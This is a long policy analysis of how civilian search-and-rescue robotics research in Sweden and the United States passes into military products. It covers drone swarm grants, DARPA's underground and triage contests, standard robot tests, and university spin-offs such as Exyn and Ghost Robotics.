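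According to Vinnova's *Drone Swarm Challenge 2025 RISE*, the state-owned research institute RISE received SEK 731,000 for its entry, a swarm of at least two drones that detect objects, reprioritise their targets in flight and coordinate by radio. It intended the results for search and rescue, disaster management and infrastructure monitoring, and planned to share them in a scientific publication. RISE describes a platform on which the operator gives general instructions and the drones work out the rest. Max Fransson, a RISE engineer, says that much of the underlying technology exists but that its civilian use is still limited.

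Sweden Dynamics, the company in Malmö, entered the same contest with almost the same budget and built a system with almost the same functions. It would have been hard to tell from the two demonstrations alone which team mainly served soldiers.

### From the challenge into Sweden Dynamics' products

The company's project, Aurora Swarm, can be followed from the grant to the product:

1. In December 2025 Vinnova gives Sweden Dynamics SEK 750,000, the most that the call allowed.
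2. The company develops software, AI models, an operator interface and drone hardware. AI-based development tools speed up some of the programming, but fitting the hardware together takes longer than planned.
3. In late May 2026 it demonstrates a system in which one operator plans, controls and monitors several drones, which search for objects, identify them, rank them and track them by themselves.
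4. It builds the results into two products, Bertil 03 and Koppla 01.
5. It receives a follow-on order for further development and validation.

These details come from *Sweden Dynamics*, Vinnova's page about the project. It lists the expected long-term effect as a stronger ability for Sweden and NATO to use autonomous drones and robots "in complex and contested environments", and does not mention searching for missing people. "Contested" is a military term for places where an enemy is trying to stop you. The company also hopes for exports and less dependence on closed foreign systems.

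Sweden Dynamics wrote this text, and Vinnova publishes it with a note that its editors have not looked at it. Companies that receive grants have an interest in reporting success, and a phrase like "strengthening Sweden Dynamics' capabilities" would fit almost any outcome. The claim of integration into two named products is more believable because it is specific and a customer who bought a Bertil 03 could check it. The admission about the slow hardware work also makes the text a little more credible.

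It is less clear what the products are. The project page doesn't describe them or identify who placed the order. *Svenska drönare från Malmö* (Berggren, 2026) reported in November that three of the company's drone models were about to reach the Swedish market, and Bertil 03 may well be one of them. Bertil is the word for B in the Swedish spelling alphabet, which would suit a series of models. Koppla means "connect", so Koppla 01 could be a radio or a control unit. These are guesses based on the names and could easily be wrong.

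There is much better evidence about the company's customers. Ideon's *Amyna Accelerate 2026* (2026) describes Sweden Dynamics' business as drone systems and swarm solutions "for Swedish and European defence needs". Ideon is a science park in Lund, and Sweden Dynamics joined its defence innovation programme, Amyna, in January 2026. Membership alone would be weak evidence, because the same intake included a maker of anti-chafing powder. The founders came from the Swedish Armed Forces and wanted to solve problems that soldiers had in the field, according to Ideon's *Minister for Defense Pål Jonsson Inaugurates Sweden Dynamics’ New Urban Drone Lab* (2026). The minister, Pål Jonson, opened the lab in June and test-flew a drone.

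The company also has civilian buyers in mind. Nordic Defence Sector's *Sweden Dynamics Establishes Drone Production with NOTE* reports an agreement with an electronics manufacturer to make parts for drones intended for "total defence", emergency services and other critical functions, so a fire brigade might use the same drone as an infantry platoon. Total defence is the Swedish policy under which military and civilian bodies prepare for war together.

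The civilian result is on record, as are two products from a company that mainly serves armed forces. The case still lacks a record that either product, or the order, is military, so it falls just short of the strongest grade, documented transfer. I think at least one of them is very likely military, and a data sheet for Bertil 03 or a purchase by the Armed Forces could settle it. The company's grant application might also help, since it may show what Sweden Dynamics told Vinnova about its intended customers. Anyone can request the application, and Vinnova must release it, apart from business secrets.

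Even with that record, this would be an odd example of rescue research crossing over to military use. Sweden Dynamics was already selling itself as a maker of military swarms in January 2026, about a month after the project started. The defence company won civilian innovation money for a surveillance task, did the task and put the results into what it was already making. It would probably have built a swarm without the SEK 750,000, though perhaps later or less well.

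Vinnova also funds work with a much clearer defence purpose. Evertiq's *Vinnova ger nära sju miljoner kronor till drönarskydd på obemannade* (2026) reports that the agency is giving nearly SEK 7 million to adapt Swiftstrike's counter-drone system for Nautrik's unmanned boats. That is more than all six projects in the swarm challenge could have received together.

### CHASS and an open operating system for swarms

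In the next, much larger stage of Swedish swarm research, the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research (SSF) is giving SEK 60 million over six years to the Center for Heterogeneous Adaptive Swarm Systems (CHASS). Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University leads the centre, together with researchers at Lund and Örebro. SSF's *They receive 60 million for the center for drone swarms* says the centre would start between May and October 2026 and train at least 14 doctoral students. SSF chose CHASS over eight other applications.

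SSF describes Saab, Sectra Communications and the armoured-vehicle maker BAE Systems Hägglunds as "dual-use relevant" industrial partners. Two smaller companies, Irnova and Deep Forestry, also take part, along with the Swedish Defence Research Agency, the civil defence agency and the civil aviation administration. Saab, Sectra and Linköping University are also on the core team at Gränsö, and CHASS will use the arena as one of its test sites.

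The centre's main product is to be SwarmOS, an operating system that lets drones, ground vehicles, ships and underwater craft work as one group with minimal human control. The arena's delegation framework already lets different makes of robot share a mission. CHASS also aims to automate a swarm's whole life cycle, so that it can assemble and configure itself, adapt to new situations and improve over time.

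The researchers plan to test the swarm on five scenarios of increasing difficulty, which Linköping University's *Research at CHASS* calls a "maturation ladder". The swarm starts by mapping large areas quickly. It then carries out search and rescue in a confined setting, guards critical infrastructure and provides drone services across a city. The final scenario is protection against drone swarms. Later scenarios build on capabilities validated in earlier ones.

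The plan is unusually explicit that search and rescue will help prepare the swarm to fight off other swarms. In most cases, one has to work out afterwards whether rescue software ended up in a defensive system. Airports and power stations also need protection from drones, and neither SSF nor the university names a military product that would come out of the centre. But an army would be an obvious customer for the last scenario, and it seems unlikely that a maker of armoured vehicles joined for the mapping.

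SSF says that CHASS will release its results as open source to encourage wide use in research and industry. Rescue services could then use SwarmOS without paying Saab, and outside researchers could look for faults. Saab's competitors could do the same, as could the people whose swarms Sweden wants protection from. Open release also makes transfer harder to trace, because a company can download the code without signing a contract with the university. If the company puts the code into a secret product, outsiders may never find out.

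### Did the army's 100-drone swarm come from Gränsö?

On 13 January 2025, Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, told a defence conference in Sälen that the Swedish Armed Forces would field a drone swarm. Jennings reports in *Sweden to field fast-tracked ‘swarming drone’ capability, says defence minister* that Saab had developed it over the previous 12 months and that a single soldier could control up to 100 small drones. Gosselin-Malo (2025) writes in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* that the demonstration video showed ten drones taking off over snowy forest and sending pictures back to the operators.

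The swarm may have come from the arena, but the evidence is circumstantial. Saab had spent years there helping academics work out how one operator can direct many robots, and had said that WASP graduates were working on its products. It then produced a working swarm in a year, which is quick for a military system and suggests that its engineers built on earlier work.

But the developers could have started from many other things. Saab had its own command systems and engineers, and had worked on unmanned systems in defence projects such as OCEAN2020. AIAA's *Saab Providing Drone Swarming Capability for Sweden’s Armed Forces* (2025), which summarises a report in Aviation Week, describes the programme as secret, so much about its origin may be hidden from outsiders. Tom's Hardware's *Swedish Army's AI drone swarm tech allows one operator to control up* attributes the programme to the war in Ukraine.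 The war explains why the army wanted a swarm quickly, but not where the software came from.

heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab* names the developer as Saab Dynamics, whereas the Saab companies on the arena's core team are Saab Kockums and Combitech. This counts slightly against the arena, although engineers in one part of a company do talk to engineers in another.

The number of drones is another reason for doubt. The bidding in the arena's delegation framework works for a handful of robots, but if 100 identical drones each bid for 100 tasks, they would send 10,000 bids before starting any task. Saab might have adapted the method, used it only between small groups of drones, or used something quite different.

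The only remaining link is that Saab appears on both the civilian and military sides. A shared firm puts the claim in the middle grade, but this is weak evidence for that grade because Saab is involved in so much Swedish research that it would probably appear on both sides even if nothing had moved between them. The Piraya case is stronger because it also has a boat type and a named person. No known engineer, algorithm or piece of code connects the army swarm to Gränsö. A thesis by a Saab employee describing the swarm's method, or a procurement document listing its software, would be much stronger evidence than another photograph of Saab's boats at a rescue demonstration.

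### What Sweden gains, and what could go wrong

The strongest argument for the arrangement is access to equipment. At Gränsö, a doctoral student can test her algorithm in real wind and waves on an unmanned naval boat, with an engineer there who knows how to fix it. She couldn't normally borrow such a boat. Small companies get the same chance. If WASP barred defence companies, it would have to buy its own boats and hire its own crew, or do more of the research in simulation.

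Rescue services may gain as well, but the evidence for this is not obviously better than the evidence for military transfer. RISE describes what swarms could do in wildfires and searches, and WASP describes demonstrations, but neither reports a lifeboat crew or fire brigade using a product from the arena. By the same standard, Sweden Dynamics' two products are stronger evidence of military transfer than either account is of rescue benefits.

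Many supporters of the arena would say that military use is one of the reasons to have it. On the day of the swarm announcement, Jonson said that Sweden must assume Russia will remain a very serious threat for the foreseeable future (*Speech by Minister for Defence Pål Jonson at the Folk och Försvar*, 2025). *Unmanned systems are more than just a “thing”*, an article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, argues that the police and the civil contingencies agency should share drones and data with the military to support the whole defence effort. In June 2026 the government appointed an inquiry into how civil defence should use drones and protect itself from them (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen tillsätter utredning om drönaranvändning i det civila försvaret*, 2026), and under a policy like this, rescue drones are already part of the country's defence.

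I find this argument fairly persuasive as a reason for Sweden to do the research, but less so as a reason to do it under the heading of public safety. A student who objects to weapons work, or a volunteer who plays a casualty in the water, might reasonably join a public-safety arena and only later discover who else uses the data. They can't make an informed choice unless somebody tells them, because they can't infer much from the label "public safety".

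Saab's position also gives it influence over what researchers work on. Its employees run the arena day to day, and a Saab subsidiary helped host the swarm challenge. Even if they never push anyone towards military problems, a defence company's engineers will find some problems more interesting than others, and a young researcher who wants a job or the use of a boat will notice which ones. This could explain why a safer-society contest had a task so well suited to reconnaissance. It could equally be a coincidence, since Vinnova had published the task months before the event and there is no known record of who proposed it.

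CHASS aims to develop swarms that need as little human control as possible. This is convenient when a swarm maps a forest fire, where the worst outcome is probably a bad map or a broken drone. If someone later arms the swarm, the same property becomes the most controversial thing about it. CHASS also studies legal questions and human-swarm interaction, which may help, but people who download SwarmOS can leave out any safeguards.

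Better records would solve some of these problems with little effort. Vinnova could ask grant winners to say what their named products are and what kind of customer placed any follow-on order. After each event, WASP could publish a list of the software and data that each company took home. Some entries would have to stay secret, but even an incomplete list would give outsiders more information than they have now.

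## United States: defence-funded contests, disaster centres and common robot tests

In the United States, a defence agency, DARPA, has paid for the rescue scenario, whereas in Sweden a civilian foundation paid for the rescue arena and defence companies joined it. Since 2018 DARPA has held two large contests in which teams, many of them from universities, sent robots to find survivors underground or to assess casualties after an ambush. DARPA has said openly that it wants the results for soldiers as well as for rescuers, but it is much harder to tell what the armed forces got for the money.

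### From the rubble to the battlefield and back

Technology moved in both directions between American rescue and military robotics from the beginning. John Blitch brought his interest in disaster robots to DARPA's Tactical Mobile Robots programme, and rescuers then used the programme's robots at the World Trade Center in September 2001. CRASAR, the rescue-robotics centre, dates from the same year.

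One of the robots used at the World Trade Center was the PackBot, a tracked machine that the company iRobot had developed under Blitch's programme. In the summer of 2002, American soldiers used PackBots to search caves in Afghanistan, and armed forces later bought thousands of them, mainly for bomb disposal. The PackBot was already a military design when it was taken to New York, so its use there before Afghanistan does not show a transfer from rescue to war. The rescue work may have contributed experience of how robots get stuck in debris, but establishing this would require a record of a change that iRobot made because of it.

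The technology moved back towards rescue in 2011, when PackBots entered reactor buildings at Fukushima that were too radioactive for people. DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded to the disaster with a contest for dexterous robots, which ended in June 2015 (RoboticsTomorrow, *Three Teams Take Top Honors at DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, 2015). In 2018, DARPA chose Endeavor Robotics, iRobot's former defence business, as one of the teams for its next rescue contest.

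CRASAR, now at Texas A&M University, works largely with drones. During the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, its researchers' software assessed damage to 415 buildings from drone pictures in about 18 minutes. Armed forces also use aerial pictures to judge damage, usually to check whether a strike destroyed its target, but the two uses are similar only in function.

### The Subterranean Challenge

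DARPA, which had already used contests to speed up the development of self-driving cars, announced the Subterranean Challenge in December 2017. In the announcement, the programme's manager, Timothy Chung, said that "warfighters and emergency responders" underground often did not know what lay ahead (DARPA, 2017). The representative scenarios in DARPA's *SubT* were all civilian: collapsed mines, cities after an earthquake, and injured or lost cavers.

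Each team had to send robots into a course it had never seen and find objects that DARPA called artifacts. In the deciding round there were 40 of them, including mannequins that stood for survivors, mobile phones, backpacks, drills and gas-filled rooms. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, give the main rules:

- The team has 30 minutes to set up and 60 minutes to search.
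- Only one person, the human supervisor, may manage the robots during the search.
- A report earns one point if it names the right type of artifact and puts it within five metres of its true position.
- Each team has a limited number of reports, so it can't guess freely.

The five-metre rule made this partly a contest in navigation without satellites. If a robot's position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, the estimate is five metres off after 500 metres, and the robot scores no points for artifacts it finds beyond that, even if it recognises them all. Teams also had to align their maps with DARPA's coordinates. A map rotated by one degree misplaces an object 300 metres away by about five metres.

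The courses were difficult in other ways. For the urban round in 2020, DARPA built a maze in an unfinished nuclear power station in Washington state. GeekWire reported that the organisers put some artifacts on ledges where only a drone could see them, and hid a mannequin that played a recorded voice. Universities could not easily build such a place for their own experiments, which is one reason for them to enter even with little hope of winning.

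DARPA also funded some of the teams. DARPA (2018) selected nine, seven with real robots and two that competed only in simulation. The seven included Carnegie Mellon, the universities of Colorado, Pennsylvania and Nevada, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Australia's national science agency CSIRO, and Endeavor Robotics. Anyone else could enter at their own expense. A self-funded team led by the Czech Technical University in Prague came third in one of the early rounds. According to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), this earned the team $200,000, and DARPA then funded it for the final, which allowed it to buy better hardware. Open entry therefore let DARPA find a foreign university that it hadn't initially selected for funding.

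The contest cost $82 million, according to Tranzatto and colleagues. Prizes came to at most $5 million for the finals and about $4 million for the earlier rounds, so almost 90% of the money must have gone on other things, such as contracts with the funded teams and building the courses. DARPA got over 300 competitors from 20 universities and 11 countries to work on one problem. It had said in 2018 that it wanted to "create a community" of teams from different fields, and that community may be more valuable to it than any of the robots.

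### What worked underground, and what failed

The final took place in September 2021 in a huge former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky. CERBERUS and CSIRO's team each scored 23 of 40 points, and CERBERUS won on the tie-break. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021), a paper from the Czech-led team, explains that tie-breaks depended on factors such as how fast a team reported its artifacts. The University of Colorado's team came third with 18 points. CERBERUS received $2 million, and Dynamo, the best team in simulation, received $750,000, according to Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*.

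CERBERUS combined walking robots, drones and a cabled roving vehicle that relayed communications. The walking robots could also drop radio modules to extend the network. The team came from universities in Nevada, Zurich, Trondheim, Berkeley and Oxford, together with the Swiss drone maker Flyability and Sierra Nevada Corporation, an American defence contractor. Olov Andersson, a member of the team, had earlier worked on the Swedish arena at Gränsö. He connects a civilian research programme in Sweden with a military contest in Kentucky, and this link is evidence of the middle grade. There is no record that he brought anything from the Swedish programme other than his skills.

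Even the best teams missed 17 artifacts. CoSTAR, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's team, had won the urban round but finished fifth in the final, to which it brought three wheeled robots, three four-legged Spots made by Boston Dynamics, and two drones. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), a paper about the team's software, reports that a camera failure disabled its artifact scoring in the first preliminary run, and that "various deployment failures" reduced both its coverage and its score in the deciding run. The organisers had to cancel the physical cave round in 2020, so the teams reached the final without a separate test in a natural cave.

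Robots that one person can supervise while they map tunnels without GPS would be useful to an army, but the evidence that an army has adopted them because of the contest is weaker. DARPA's page about the challenge lists the artifacts, prizes and participants, but no military unit or product that used the results. According to Robohub's *Exploring the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, Chung managed both the Subterranean Challenge and DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme, which developed swarms for combat. He knew what the best underground teams could do, and presumably remembered it when he worked on the swarms. This shows that knowledge could have moved between the programmes, but doesn't identify any that did.

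Some of the contestants founded companies, which can be easier to trace than what a programme manager remembers.

### The Triage Challenge

Triage means deciding which casualties need help first. After a large accident or attack, a few medics may have to do this for dozens of people. In DARPA's Triage Challenge, drones and ground robots look for casualties, assess them from a distance and send medics a list showing where each person is and how badly they are hurt. In a parallel contest, teams used hospital data to predict which patients would need life-saving treatment.

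For the first event, in September 2024, DARPA built three courses in Georgia: a battlefield, a convoy ambush and an airplane crash. According to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*, teams had 20 to 30 minutes per course, and their robots had to stay at least a metre from each casualty. The conditions were fairly easy. Pamplin's *DARPA Triage Challenge* (2026) describes 9 to 18 casualties per course, who lay still and well apart in daylight and responded when a robot spoke to them. Human operators could steer the robots. Even so, six of the 11 teams scored nothing on at least two of the three courses, according to results in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*.

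The second event, in autumn 2025, simulated a C-130 crash and a night ambush, with up to 30 casualties on a course. Some could walk, some lay partly hidden, and some got better or worse during the run. Courses could also include smoke, darkness, and the sounds of gunshots and explosions. DARPA's *Systems Competition* required full autonomy, but Pamplin, the programme's manager, describes autonomy that year as only "preferred", so some scores may reflect human help.

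For each casualty, a team could earn up to 25 points before bonuses:

- **Location:** 5 points for a position close enough to the true one.
- **Severe bleeding and breathing trouble:** 4 points for each correct answer, with 2 points off for a wrong one.
- **Heart rate and breathing rate:** 1 point each if the estimate is close enough.
- **Wounds:** 1 point for each of four parts of the body, with 1 point off for each mistake.
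- **Alertness:** 2 points each for judging the person's eyes, speech and movement, with 2 points off for each mistake.

The penalties were so small that teams could expect to gain points by guessing. A team that tossed a coin to decide whether someone was bleeding severely would gain 4 points half the time and lose 2 the other half, an average gain of 1 point. If only a quarter of the casualties were bleeding severely, a team could always answer "absent" and average 2.5 points without examining anyone. The scores are good enough to rank the teams, but they don't show what share of injuries a robot recognised.

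Teams found people with standard image detectors, including versions of YOLO. Some estimated heart rate from tiny changes in skin colour, or breathing from small movements detected by radar. Teams also had robots ask casualties questions and used language models to interpret the answers. Much of this depends on the person wanting help, and an enemy soldier wouldn't tell a robot about their injuries.

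These were the six highest totals in 2025:

| Team | Led by | DARPA funding | C-130 crash | Night ambush | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Battelle, a research organisation | Yes | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | University of Maryland | Yes | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | Independent team | No | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | University of Pennsylvania | Yes | 321 | 162 | 483 |
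| UAS-DTU | Students at Delhi Technological University | No | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh | Yes | 176 | 181 | 357 |

Universities led four of the six teams. The two teams without DARPA funding scored best in the dark, although a single run isn't enough to show that they were better at night. They also won the only prizes, $300,000 and $150,000, because DARPA didn't let funded teams compete for prize money until the final. The same rule had applied the year before, when DART also came first but could not collect the prize (DARPA, 2024).

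The challenge has trained many students. University of Pennsylvania's *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* describes a team with robotics professors, trauma doctors and over 20 student researchers. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU, Pitt Researchers Move Forward in 3-Year, $7M DARPA Triage Challenge* reports that the university's team controlled its robots from ground stations in the first phase and would concentrate on autonomy in the second. DARPA's rules pushed the teams towards autonomy, and doctoral students worked on autonomous search for the military because they needed it to stay in the contest.

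### The final at Disaster City

The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site for rescuers near Texas A&M. This time DARPA required autonomy and let each team use up to ten robots. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes four separate tests, which DARPA called gates. Robots had to find casualties within 15 minutes, pick out the severely injured within five, identify particular injuries, and measure heart and breathing rates. The best teams then worked with medics, who entered the course five minutes after the robots.

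In this last stage, half of the main score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties. The other half depended on whether the medics treated severely injured people in time and whether the team chose the right people to evacuate. Teams received a bonus if their machines worked autonomously for at least 60% of the run.

RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, won the grand prize of $1.5 million. In the deciding scenario, a tornado had just struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some of them in collapsed buildings, basements and cars. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three Spots (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). DART came second and received $500,000. The Delhi students won $300,000 for the best overall performance on the gates by a self-funded team.

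According to DARPA's published list of winners, DART won three of the four gates and RoboScout won only the one for heart and breathing rates, but RoboScout saved the most simulated lives with the medics. RoboScout's robots may have given the medics information that was easier to use, even if DART's were better at collecting it. Luck may also explain the result, since few runs decide a championship and the medics' own choices affect the outcome.

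The teams' information had to work with TAK, map-sharing software that the US military developed and that soldiers and many civilian responders now use. A combat medic or a fire brigade could therefore see a winning team's casualty reports on a familiar kind of map. DARPA also had a naval research centre run the monitoring and scoring, so military engineers got a detailed record of how every finalist's robots performed.

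### One contest, several descriptions

DARPA has fairly consistently said that its contests have both military and civilian aims, but the emphasis changes with the audience. On the old website for the Subterranean Challenge, *Revolutionize How We Operate In The Underground Domain*, DARPA invited ideas for "combat operations or disaster response scenarios". Pamplin's summary of the Triage Challenge starts from a "DoD [Department of Defense] Problem" and lists the challenge alongside programmes on battlefield anaesthetics and blood substitutes. DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* has a military title but introduces triage with earthquakes and large accidents. Reporting on the 2025 event, DARPA (2025) said that its challenges connect basic research with "practical applications for military and national security needs" and that it also hoped to save lives in civilian crises.

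The universities tend to emphasise rescue when they describe their work. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon, says the triage robots could help at crash sites and in natural disasters. Pennsylvania's team says it wants to assist first responders. The Czech-led team described the aim of the Subterranean Challenge as advancing search-and-rescue robotics. These descriptions are true, and rescue may be why these researchers joined, but a student who read only her own university's description could miss the military purpose. The University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* is more direct, and describes one of the 2025 scenarios as a night-time assault on a convoy.

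Rescue scenarios probably make it easier for DARPA to recruit people who would refuse to work on weapons, but DARPA has not hidden its military interest in these contests. It mentioned warfighters in its first announcement of the Subterranean Challenge, and two of the three triage courses in 2024 were openly military. DARPA also has a good technical reason to choose rescue, because a collapsed building tests perception, navigation and communication at once. It can also publish the results, invite foreigners and let journalists watch, which it couldn't do with a raid on an enemy tunnel.

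The military use of the Triage Challenge is much less troubling than the word "military" might suggest, because many people who refuse to work on weapons would gladly help a wounded soldier. But the first gate requires finding people quickly and autonomously in cluttered terrain and reporting their coordinates, which a reconnaissance swarm also has to do. The later gates are far more specific to medicine, so the search software is a greater misuse concern than the heart-rate sensors.

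DARPA has since announced another such contest, *Surgical*, which offers $3.5 million in prizes for robots that help with trauma surgery and eventually perform it. The robots would benefit soldiers first and civilian hospitals second.

### How a standard robot test works

A contest can show which system did best on a particular day. A fire brigade or an army that wants to buy 50 robots also needs to know how reliable they are, such as whether a robot can climb a staircase 20 times without falling. NIST develops tests to measure this, with support from the Department of Homeland Security, and the standards body ASTM International publishes them.

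One of these tests uses a lane with a floor of wooden ramps that tilt by 15 degrees in different directions. The operator sits out of sight of the robot and drives it in figures of eight using only its cameras. Each completed lap counts as a repetition. The tester records a failure if the robot tips over, gets stuck or needs someone to touch it, and reports the number of successes and failures and the time they took. Other tests check whether a robot can climb stairs, manipulate objects, read small symbols through its camera or stay in radio contact.

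The repetitions matter because a robot can get lucky. A robot that succeeds on 80% of laps has a roughly 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing ten in a row, so ten clean laps are fairly good evidence that a robot is better than that. They do less to distinguish a good robot from an excellent one, since a robot that succeeds on 90% of laps has a 35% chance of completing all ten. The buyer would need 22 clean laps to reduce that chance to about 10%. By comparison, teams in the Subterranean final had a single hour to compete for a $2 million prize.

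RoboCup Rescue, an international competition mostly for student teams, uses the same kinds of ramps, stairs and obstacles. Teams earn points in separate tests of mobility, dexterity, mapping and exploration, and the best go on to harder courses that combine them. The league lets NIST try out new tests on many different robots and gives students a cheap way to find their robot's weaknesses.

These tests can influence military robots without any transfer of technology. If a bomb-disposal unit and a student league use the same ramps, students who want to win will build robots closer to what the unit wants to buy. This can happen even if their university shares no code and doesn't know the unit exists. Shared tests also let a military buyer compare a civilian robot directly with a military one, which helps small companies with no military contacts.

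It's less certain how much military buyers have relied on the scores. The best evidence is NIST's figure of over $60 million in purchases that specified the tests, but NIST developed the tests itself, and the figure combines military and civilian bomb-disposal work. It still makes some military use very likely. Showing how much the tests mattered in a particular purchase would require a request for bids that sets a required score and a contract with the company whose robot met it.

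Government buyers also try robots less formally. In October 2026, Homeland Security reported that it had taken first responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess mobile radio networks and a robot called Cerberus, which is unrelated to the team CERBERUS. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes uses such as sending the robot ahead of a bomb technician. It gives no repetitions or scores, so a buyer couldn't compare the robot with a rival. The Homeland Security robot is a modified Spot, the machine that CoSTAR used underground and RoboScout used in Texas. Spot is a commercial product, so organisations that buy it may have nothing else in common.

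### An openly military programme in Texas

The Army works directly with roboticists at the University of Texas at Austin and doesn't need a rescue scenario to attract them. The collaboration began in 2019, a year after Army Futures Command, which is responsible for modernising the Army, set up its headquarters in Austin.

Having a scientist, Garrett Warnell, in the computer science department gives the Army influence it couldn't get from a contest. DARPA has to set a contest task and wait a year to see what the teams bring. Warnell can hear about a student's idea the week she has it and mention that it might also work on an off-road vehicle. Peter Stone's navigation algorithm reached the Army's research centres by a similarly short route, which we know because everyone involved willingly announced it.

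Prize contests helped DARPA find teams that an Army scientist in Austin was unlikely to come across, such as a group of drone enthusiasts in Delhi and a robotics laboratory in Prague. DARPA also got teams to pay for some of the research themselves. The Army's programme in Texas is better suited to following one line of work for years, including adapting software from one robot to another.

For researchers, the main difference is how much they know at the start. A student in Austin who joins a project with Warnell knows that the Army is involved and can ask him what it wants. A student on a triage team can find the same information on DARPA's website, though it may appear after several pictures of earthquakes. Her university will also normally have to disclose the funding.

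## Start-ups and open-source software that carry research into military products

When the Subterranean Challenge ended in 2021, several teams had software that could guide robots through unmapped places without satellite signals. Some researchers took what they had learned into companies. Other robotics researchers had long been giving their code away. An army can get civilian research by either route without dealing with the university.

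### From laboratory to company

The route through a company usually has five steps:

1. A team builds software in a laboratory or for a contest.
2. The university licenses it to a new company, or the researchers leave and take only what they know.
3. The company rewrites the software to run reliably on robots that customers already own.
4. Investors cover the losses while it looks for buyers.
5. It sells to civilian customers, armed forces or both, often through a separate defence subsidiary.

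In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities own most inventions they make with federal money and license them to companies, while the government keeps a free licence to use them. The US Army may therefore already have the right to use a navigation method from a DARPA-funded laboratory, but it still needs someone to turn the method into a product. Graduates can also take knowledge that the licence doesn't cover, such as why earlier versions of the method failed, to any employer.

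### Two companies from one Penn laboratory

Exyn Technologies went through all five steps. The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory had researched small drones for years under Vijay Kumar, and Exyn began to commercialise that research in 2014, according to GRASP Lab's *Exyn Technologies, Inc*. Benjamin Williams, who joined the company around 2019, described his job in GRASP Lab's *Exyn Technologies goes public with a robot that maps where humans can’t* (2026): "My charter was to productize the research".

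Exyn's product lets an operator mark out a box on a screen and send a robot to map the space inside it without GPS, an existing map or a pilot. The company started with a gold mine in Bulgaria. Miners need to measure the cavities they blast, and the older method was to push a laser scanner in on a long pole. Exyn says its drone cut the average survey from 27 minutes to 15 and kept surveyors at least 40 feet (12 metres) from unsupported rock.

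Exyn sold shares to the public in May 2026 and is legally liable for how its prospectus describes the business. Exyn Technologies' *Prospectus* (2026) states that the company adapted some of its algorithms from public research but that its own implementation is proprietary, so it seems that mostly people and ideas moved from Penn. The prospectus lists "contested battlefields" among the places Exyn's robots can map, but of the company's 49 customers in 2025, 24 were in mining, 22 in surveying and related work, and only three were government-related. Exyn wrote that it "plan[s] to contract" with the Department of Defense.

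Exyn's defence ties predate that plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that its early money included DARPA funding and an investment from In-Q-Tel, which backs technology companies that sell to the CIA. Soon after the share sale, Exyn announced that its defence subsidiary, Range, had agreed to lend its system to US Special Operations Command for evaluation and had joined Asylon Robotics in inspection work at an Air Force maintenance complex in Georgia. Asylon has a $2.34 million contract there to automate aircraft inspections, according to SBCC's *Innovative Small Business Asylon Robotics Advances Air Force Aircraft Inspection Modernization* (2026), but Exyn's share is not public. MyChesCo's *Exyn Adds Mining and Government Contracts Across Three Continents* also mentions work involving the US Army Corps of Engineers, without giving sums. The Corps builds many dams and levees, so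 that work may not be military in any meaningful sense.

Exyn belongs at the top of the middle grade because the same company works on both the civilian and military sides, and it says that Range repackages software first tested with commercial customers. A contract naming the software would make this a documented transfer, although the military task is inspecting parked aircraft, which is not the use of autonomy that most people worry about.

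Ghost Robotics reached armed forces much faster. Its founders, Avik De and Gavin Kenneally, worked on legged robots in Daniel Koditschek's part of GRASP, and Penn Engineering's *Introducing Ghost Robotics and Minitaur* describes the company as a spin-off based on the laboratory's advances. Koditschek advised the company while supervising Kenneally's doctorate, according to Penn Engineering. The company joined UPstart, a Penn programme for start-ups "founded on Penn technology".

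Responding to a lawsuit from its rival Boston Dynamics, Ghost Robotics (2022) stated that it grew out of De and Kenneally's doctoral research and that the US Air Force, Army and special forces had adopted its robots. It named the four-legged Vision 60 as its flagship. On its website, the company reports more than 25 national security customers and more than 450 robots shipped (Ghost Robotics). This is a documented transfer of university research, because the university and the company agree about the origin and the company names both the product and its military users. However, the evidence of military use comes only from the company and doesn't include contract sums or dates. The original research was about how to make a robot walk, not specifically about rescue.

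Koditschek came to regret the association. 34th Street (2026), a Penn student magazine, reported that in 2021 he published an open letter demanding that the company remove every reference to his laboratory from its website and promotional literature. Removing the name would not take back what his students had learned. The same article quotes a defence of the university's position, that anybody at Penn who builds a weapon is "not doing it on Penn's time". This is probably accurate, but the work a spin-off does outside the university still builds on research done there.

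Student protesters have called on Penn to cut its ties with Ghost Robotics, partly over Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli army used robot dogs to explore tunnels there, but The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) could not confirm that the company made them. Ghost Robotics' 2022 statement lists Israel among the allied governments that adopted its technology, which makes it more plausible that the company made these robots but does not show where any particular robot went.

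### Emesent and the contest in the mine

Emesent, a spin-out from CSIRO, was already working on drones for underground mines when DARPA launched the Subterranean Challenge. It competed with CSIRO and the Georgia Institute of Technology on the team that finished second. CSIRO says its robotics group received up to $4.5 million from DARPA to compete, and that the team won another $1 million in the final.

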